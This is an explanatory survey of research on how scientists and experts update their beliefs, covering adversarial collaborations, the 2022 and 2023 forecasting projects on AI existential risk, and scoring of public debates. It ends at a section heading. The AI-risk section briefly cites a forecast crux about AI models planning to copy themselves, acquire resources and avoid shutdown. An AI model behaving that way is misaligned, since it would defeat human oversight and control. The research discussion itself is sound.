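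The comparison is imperfect because nobody has tested how the same scientists respond to an argument and to new data about the same claim. The psychologists also had to estimate a single number that the replication measured directly, whereas the economists had to decide which of two analyses of old records was better. New data can lead to disputes about whether a replication was faithful to the original, though rivals can reduce these disputes by designing a test together.

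### Whether fields change when their leaders die

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents change their minds.

Azoulay and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, comparing their research areas with similar areas whose leading scientist lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth less in the area. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and were especially likely to produce highly cited papers.

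Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own area. Direct obstruction does not seem to be the main explanation, since few of these leaders were in a position to control journals or research funds when they died. Outsiders' reluctance could leave too few people working on promising approaches, the problem that worried Kitcher.

These results support Planck's view that a death can open a field to new ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and did not measure beliefs, so they cannot show that the leading scientists had heard good arguments and rejected them. Some may never have heard the arguments.

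Other evidence on eminent scientists is mixed. Teplitskiy and colleagues' most cited reviewers were the least willing to change their minds. In Buchner and colleagues' survey, however, respondents who had published in one of their field's top five journals sided with Albouy more strongly than the others. McDiarmid and colleagues' psychologists changed their estimates over a few replication projects, so the change didn't require a new generation of researchers.

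## Experiments designed jointly by rival scientists

In an adversarial collaboration, rival scientists design a test together, which makes it harder for the losing side to object that the test was unfair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and spent years promoting it.

### Kahneman's case against angry science

Journals usually handle disputes by printing a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman calls this "angry science". A typical critic caricatures the opposing view, refutes its weakest argument and declares total victory. The original authors then reply without conceding anything. Kahneman disliked these exchanges so much that he stopped answering hostile papers.

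In an adversarial collaboration, each side first states what it expects to happen. The rivals then agree on an experiment for which their predictions differ, and on what each result would mean. An arbiter trusted by both sides settles disputes about the design and records what each side agreed to. The rivals publish the results together, with separate interpretations if they still disagree.

One early project was about regret. Kahneman had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that regret over inaction is wistful and not very painful. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so neither side was entirely right.

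All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations ended with messy results that contradicted predictions from both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was a good sign. He believed that scientists unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their own theories, and that a rival will push for experiments that could prove them wrong.

Kahneman also counted joint discussion as adversarial collaboration. He and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition, took six or seven years to agree on when people should trust it, and their basic attitudes still differed. A later project on AI risk also used the term "adversarial collaboration" without running an experiment.

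### Why a failed prediction seldom ends a dispute

Kahneman did not expect the method to change many minds. He joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they need to explain away an unwelcome result. Years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when her experiments contradicted his theory.

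His explanation was that before an experiment, a theorist has to work forward from the theory and may not think of the extra assumption that would produce the result the rival predicted. Once the result is known, it is much easier to work backward to that assumption.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference it can make if a scientist revises her prediction after seeing the result. Suppose a theorist is 80% confident in her theory. She agrees beforehand that a certain result has a 10% chance of occurring if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is right. If it occurs, her confidence should fall to 33%. But suppose she then thinks of a reason why her theory would have produced that result 60% of the time. With this new figure, her confidence falls only to 75%.

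A scientist who has second thoughts after seeing a result may be right, since she could have overlooked something real. But she invented her explanation to fit that result, so it needs its own test. When Kahneman worked with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they accepted in advance that the first study would be inconclusive. Each side could then design one more experiment.

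Kahneman and Hertwig were studying why people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They still disagreed after three experiments, as Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) recount in *How do scientific views change?* Kahneman thought people were making a logical error, and Hertwig thought people understood the sentences differently from how the experimenters had intended.

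### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that both results were valid and, again with Mellers's help, looked for an explanation that fit both. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) presents their explanation.

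The 2010 study used about 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt a lot of worry the day before. Killingsworth asked 33,391 employed adults on their phones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

The rivals suspected that the levelling-off applied only to an unhappy minority. They predicted that it would appear at about $100,000, based on the earlier threshold and inflation, and then looked for it in Killingsworth's existing data rather than collecting more.

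The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income counts as the same increase. People at the 15th percentile were happier than 15% of people in their income band.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
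| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Above $100,000, happiness showed no significant change with income at the lowest three percentiles. Nearer the middle, it kept rising at about the same rate as below $100,000, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster. All these differences are small. The typical person with an income of $250,000 scored about five points higher out of 100 than the typical person with $15,000.

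Killingsworth and colleagues also explained how each side had gone wrong. Most people gave cheerful answers to the yes-or-no questions Kahneman and Deaton used, so the answers could distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not happy people from very happy ones. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the different patterns among the least and most happy.

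Kahneman gave up the claim that the levelling-off applied to people in general. Most such projects don't come this close to a concession. Deaton took no part, and the paper says readers should not assume he agrees with it.

Arslan (2024) criticizes this solution in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointing out that the rivals assumed a threshold at $100,000 rather than estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They fitted separate lines below and above it, which allowed happiness to jump suddenly at the threshold. When Arslan required the lines to meet, he found no significant change of slope at any of the percentiles the rivals had discussed. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight line.

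Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to the statement that the suffering of unhappy people diminishes as income rises. The data compare different people with different incomes. To conclude that more money would relieve unhappy people's suffering, one must assume that income causes the difference and that the unhappiest people would still be the unhappiest if everyone earned more. Killingsworth and colleagues had said they were only describing associations, although they used words such as "gain" for convenience.

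The compromise let both sides keep a version of their original finding, so neither had much reason to attack it. Popper's warning about critics who share a blind spot therefore applies to former rivals too, and outsiders still need to check what the rivals agree on.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

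*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) presented the plan before the consortium announced any results. Supporters of both theories had helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each and watched for particular targets. Many of the pictures were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity involved in seeing from activity involved in doing the task.

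The researchers scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where brain activity occurs. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which tracks the timing of activity by measuring the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the two methods that required no surgery, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

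| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Passed: activity at the back of the brain revealed both the kind of picture and which way it faced | Mixed: prefrontal activity revealed the kind of picture but little or nothing about which way it faced |
| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Passed: some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture | Failed: prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
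| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Failed: synchrony at the back of the brain was brief | Failed on the agreed measure, though an exploratory measure found the predicted connection |

The missing response when pictures disappeared is the most serious problem for workspace theory. A blank screen replaced the picture, so people's experience clearly changed, and the theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect it.

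The main failure of integrated information theory is easier to attribute to the method. The theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as people saw the picture. But the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas needed for this test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory passed the test on the second question, but that test was fairly lenient, because lasting information about one feature was enough. Information about which way a face pointed faded after about half a second, even when people could still see the face.

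Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and gave supporters of each theory space to interpret the findings. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data. The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, but did not directly test its mathematical or computational core, so supporters can reinterpret the results by keeping the core and changing the claim about the brain.

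Supporters of the same two theories have also agreed to further tests. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan experiments in monkeys and mice. The group includes Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory.

### The letter about pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 scholars published an open letter calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience". ScienceAlert describes the letter as an apparent response to media coverage of the results. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the letter caused an uproar among researchers.

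According to The Conversation, the signatories worried that experiments had tested only some aspects of the theory. One of the theory's stranger implications is that an inactive grid of connected logic gates would be conscious. Opponents of the letter replied that no current theory of consciousness has been fully tested. The philosopher David Chalmers, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, compared the accusation to using a nuclear bomb in a regional dispute.

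In the month the full results appeared, IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) still argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The experiment could not resolve that objection, because the consortium had chosen predictions that it could test. An agreement about what counts as a fair test also binds only the people who made it, so outsiders may object to the choice of theories or the publicity a test gives them.

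### What participants reported

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in earlier projects whether they or their rivals had changed their views. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. About 34% said views had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One person in the last group said that their studies showed when each side's intuition was correct.

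No one said the results favoured their opponent's side more than their own. Five people complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in certain circumstances.

These answers come from an unusually successful group, since all the respondents had completed or nearly completed a project and nobody who had abandoned one replied. People who suspect that their theory is weak may also avoid joint tests. Isch and colleagues relied on what participants remembered and did not measure their credences before and after.

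They offer two main explanations for the lack of concessions. The results may have been mixed, so nobody had reason to give up a whole theory. An arbiter who had worked on several projects said the results usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating. Alternatively, the participants may have interpreted the evidence in their own favour, even after agreeing on the test.

Mixed results would explain why nobody admitted total defeat, but not why participants often thought the results supported their own side more, since the results cannot favor both rivals. Biased interpretation would explain this, but so would winners being more likely to answer the survey. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could record each side's predictions and likelihood ratios beforehand, then compare the change in credence those figures imply with the actual change.

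### Three laboratories over several years

Cowan and colleagues had more time to change their minds than most adversaries. Their three groups disagreed about working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. In the multicomponent theory, separate systems in the brain store different kinds of information. In the time-based resource-sharing theory, memories fade unless people refresh them by rehearsal or attention. In the embedded-processes theory, people can keep only about three separate items in the focus of attention.

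In their experiments, people memorised some letters, did simple arithmetic for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The researchers adjusted each task so that a participant doing it alone would be right about 80% of the time. They then measured how much performance dropped when people did both. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first four experiments. A later study included people aged 18 to 81.

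| Finding | Multicomponent | Time-based resource-sharing | Embedded-processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters hardly affected arithmetic | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Doing arithmetic made people forget letters | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| The cost of doing both tasks grew with age | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Older people could prioritise one task as well as younger people | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |

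Each theory correctly predicted two of these four findings. Cowan and colleagues say their views "remain rather entrenched", but each group has modified its theory to account for the shared data, and the theories' predictions have become more similar. The researchers suspect that any group working alone would have written up the same results in a way that favoured its own theory.

Theories can grow more similar without getting better. Cowan and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who contrasted changes that keep a theory useful with awkward additions made only to protect it. Three theories can all come to fit the same results through such additions. If a revised theory also predicts new findings correctly, its supporters have a better reason to think it has improved.

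Later publications show little sign of a concession. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024) praises the project for making researchers study each other's models in depth, but describes most other accounts as sharing the multicomponent model's core features and differing mainly in detail and emphasis. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023), Robert Logie, who represented that model in the collaboration, argues that people use different strategies for the same task, so averages across participants may mislead theorists.

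The rivals' agreement on the data is still an advantage over an ordinary exchange of criticism. The two sides in the dispute over colonial death rates could not agree on the figures, whereas the memory researchers accept the same results and argue only about what they mean. A scientist outside the three groups can see which predictions failed without having to decide whose experiment to trust. Part of the benefit again goes to Mill's bystander, even if the rivals keep their theories.

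### Help from AI

Adversarial collaborations are rare partly because rivals have to do so much work before they can begin. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues gave some of this work to AI models. The dispute was about why people who see a display of faces overestimate the share that belongs to a minority group. One question was whether they overestimate it more when the group is also a minority where they live.

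The AI models extracted each side's claims from the published debate, organised them to show where the sides disagreed, and proposed experiments. The researchers turned these proposals into two preregistered experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People overestimated the share of minority faces, more so when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

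The question was much narrower than whether a theory of consciousness is true, and the experiments measured the disputed effect directly. This may have helped the camps converge, much as psychologists adjusted their estimates when replications measured the effects in question. Other disagreements about the same phenomenon have continued in print. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter published in February 2026, disputes a model in which people shift their estimates toward the share they expect a minority to have. Under that model, if the expected share is at most 50% and the true share is 45%, estimates cannot exceed 50%, but participants gave estimates above 50%.

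Mellers and colleagues suggest that AI can make collaboration easier to start and help it seem fair, because the model belongs to neither camp. They did not compare their procedure with adversarial collaboration without AI or with any other way of resolving disputes, so the clear experimental result may have brought the camps together with little help from the AI.

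## Long arguments between forecasters and experts about AI risk

No experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so people who disagree about it must rely on arguments and forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting tournaments, has twice had such people argue for weeks or months and recorded how their probability estimates changed.

### The 2022 tournament

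The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute has elsewhere reported 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

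Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In principle this is a better incentive than most debaters have, because participants gain nothing by persuading others of something false. But nobody will know for decades whose forecasts about 2100 were right.

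Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

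The researchers say the continued disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners like those in Aumann's agreement theorem. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the researchers' explanation, but someone who honestly expects AI progress to speed up would also make moderate forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for 2100.

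Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said that people posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. Another said they had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

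### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute designed a second project partly to answer these criticisms. In it, 22 people argued about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and later in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, whom the researchers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

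Most of the discussion took place on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics had extra reading and could question AI risk specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

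| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The median concerned participant's odds were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end.

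Argument may have caused little of even this convergence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political and public response as a reason. One of these went from 25% to 20%, the same change as the group's median, because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, the sort of change that discussion might produce.

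The project had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without arguing. Such a group would have helped to separate these causes. In a group of eleven, the median is just one person's forecast. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to experts with more moderate views.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on reducing risks from AI, paid for the project. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the sceptics' reading. This might have biased the discussion toward concern, but the sceptics barely changed their views, so that bias can't easily explain why the two groups still disagreed. The researchers also sought participants who communicated well and were willing to collaborate, which should have made agreement more likely.

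### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might not have engaged with each other properly, or they might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, about the more distant future, or about how to reason in general.

The researchers tested the first explanation by asking participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that arguments for AI risk rest on theory with little direct evidence. Concerned participants listed much the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's worries that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe and that commercial incentives discourage caution.

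This makes simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said without being asked that it hadn't. A person can also repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But Alexander's explanation looks much weaker given that the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject.

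### How much a crux could change

If the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, then learning what happened should bring their views closer. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each crux, they estimated the probability that it would occur and what their credence in an existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers calculated what that credence should be if the crux did not occur.

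Suppose a participant has a credence of 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the participant's credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A participant's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they would hold after each possible answer to a crux, weighted by how likely each answer is. If they expected to become less worried on average, they should already be less worried. A crux's usefulness depends on how far each answer would move their credence and how likely that answer is.

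The researchers measured this with the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer should improve a forecast's score under a logarithmic scoring rule. If u is the present credence, the improvement from moving to a new credence v is

v × ln(v/u) + (1 − v) × ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

In the example, this is about 0.123 if the crux occurs and 0.006 if it doesn't, averaging 0.029. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 on average, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the final answer. The best question was also about 5% as informative for the median concerned participant, and nearly 10% for the median sceptic, though sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

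Someone with a very low credence can't expect to raise it much. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was an 11% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, their average future credence would be at least 0.11%, more than it is now. So no single crux could have been likely to bring a typical sceptic close to 25%.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The table shows the forecasts of Blake and Yael, the aliases of the pair that the researchers used to represent the two groups.

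| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present credence in a catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds these capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the crux a 15% chance of occurring and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. Using this probability to weight the gaps if the crux does or does not occur gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and applied it to the original gap. By either figure, the best shared crux would remove only about one point of disagreement.

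Even that point depends on whose probability is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. If Blake's 15% is right, it is about 20.9 points. The two would come closer mainly if no evaluator found the dangerous capabilities and Yael became less worried. If an evaluator did find them, the gap would grow to 30 points, although both would have become more worried.

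Several popular topics were poor cruxes. In both groups, the median participant's view of AI risk would not have changed based on whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require tests before companies deployed AI systems.

All these calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to future events. The concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if AI caused two large disasters by 2030 was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a more detailed version. They had often said that particular policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were taking an interest. The researchers also didn't ask about combinations of cruxes, and several surprises together might change minds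 more than one could.

### Distant futures and different ways of reasoning

The groups agreed more about the long run than their main forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's median forecasts, which need not add up to 100%.

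| When a bad outcome first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that robotics would develop slowly, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

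But the similar totals over a thousand years make the groups seem closer than they are, because the category includes very different events and the groups expected different ones. The median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics.

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about unfamiliar events in general. Sceptics argued that extinction would require a long chain of events, and that such chains rarely happen. Concerned participants replied that survival also requires a long chain.

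If extinction requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only about 33%. The arithmetic is valid in both cases, so the result depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived.

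The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried about AI. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Participants probably meant that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Even so, evidence that would persuade one group's experts might not persuade the other group.

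Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these differences in worldview partly from comments in the discussions and did not test them separately. "A difference in worldview" can also become a label for any disagreement that other explanations don't account for. The different reactions to the safety researchers are stronger evidence, because participants put numbers on them.

### How the forecasts have turned out

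By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

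| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the experts' view of near-term AI progress. But all four results reflect AI models improving faster than people expected, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to that of a single result.

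Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast was that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

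Some of the 2023 cruxes would do little to bring the groups together even if they occurred. One was whether AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The median sceptic expected to put the risk from AI at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

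The question about dangerous capabilities resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three capabilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation, so a single alarming incident would not be enough. The participants' forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* end in May 2023, so they can't show whether anyone has changed their mind since.

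### Why near-term accuracy does not settle the forecast for 2100

Forecasting accuracy so far gives little help in choosing which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the danger. Accuracy on a mixture of questions about energy, weapons and AI may be a poor guide to who understands AI risk.

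Results on AI alone are more relevant, but they bear on only part of the disagreement. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, ten years later than it did, and anyone who was that far off should probably expect powerful AI sooner. But the sceptics in the 2023 project already thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. The Olympiad result is weak evidence on their main disagreements with the concerned group, which were whether powerful AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, whether it could kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time.

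There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast technology many decades ahead. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Even if he has affirmed it, which would favor the experts, the two sides could still disagree about what such an AI would do.

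## Public debates between experts: audience votes and case histories

The participants in the 2023 project on AI risk argued for eight weeks without an audience. Most public debates between experts last an evening, and at some the audience votes. Other public debates ended without a vote, but later observations showed which side was right.

### Scoring a debate by its swing

Intelligence Squared US, a debate series now called Open to Debate, has two or three experts argue for a motion and the same number argue against it. Each speaker gives a seven-minute opening statement, the teams question each other for about half an hour, and each speaker then gives a two-minute closing statement. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the winner is the side whose share of the vote rises more. If support for a motion rises from 40% to 45% and opposition rises from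 35% to 43%, the opponents win, although more of the audience still supports the motion.

Audiences do change their minds. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) examined 119 debates, counting only people who had taken a side. On average, opinion moved 10.3 points toward the winner. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics, perhaps because audiences knew less about science and had no party line to follow. Some of this movement comes from the scoring rule. The winner is defined as the side that gained more, so winners would show an average gain even if opinion drifted at random.

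A small net shift can also hide many changes of mind. After a debate about the state of Western democracy, Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* reported that 8% of the audience had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and another 8% had switched the other way. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, and the people who had been undecided determined the result.

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) used the transcripts to compare winners with losers. Winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion, usually to challenge them. A statistical model based on such habits predicted the winner up to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one that counted laughter and applause.

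Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, also considered what the speakers talked about. Some subjects seem to favour one side however well anyone presents them. For example, the execution of innocent people favours opponents of the death penalty. A model that combined subject matter with style picked the winner in 74% of 118 debates, compared with 66% for style alone. People who didn't know the results rated 44% of the winners' topics as strong, against 30% of the losers'. So content matters as well as delivery, but a strong topic here is one that persuades people, not necessarily one that leads them to the truth.

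A swing cannot measure accuracy, because most of these motions have no checkable answer. The largest swing in Drutman's collection, 46 points, went to a team arguing that men are finished. The vote also doesn't measure how confident people are. A drop in confidence in the motion from 95% to 55% may not change a person's vote, even though a drop from 51% to 49% may. And if 90% of an audience already holds the correct view, the side defending it can gain at most 10 points, while its opponents can gain up to 90.

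### The advantage of starting behind

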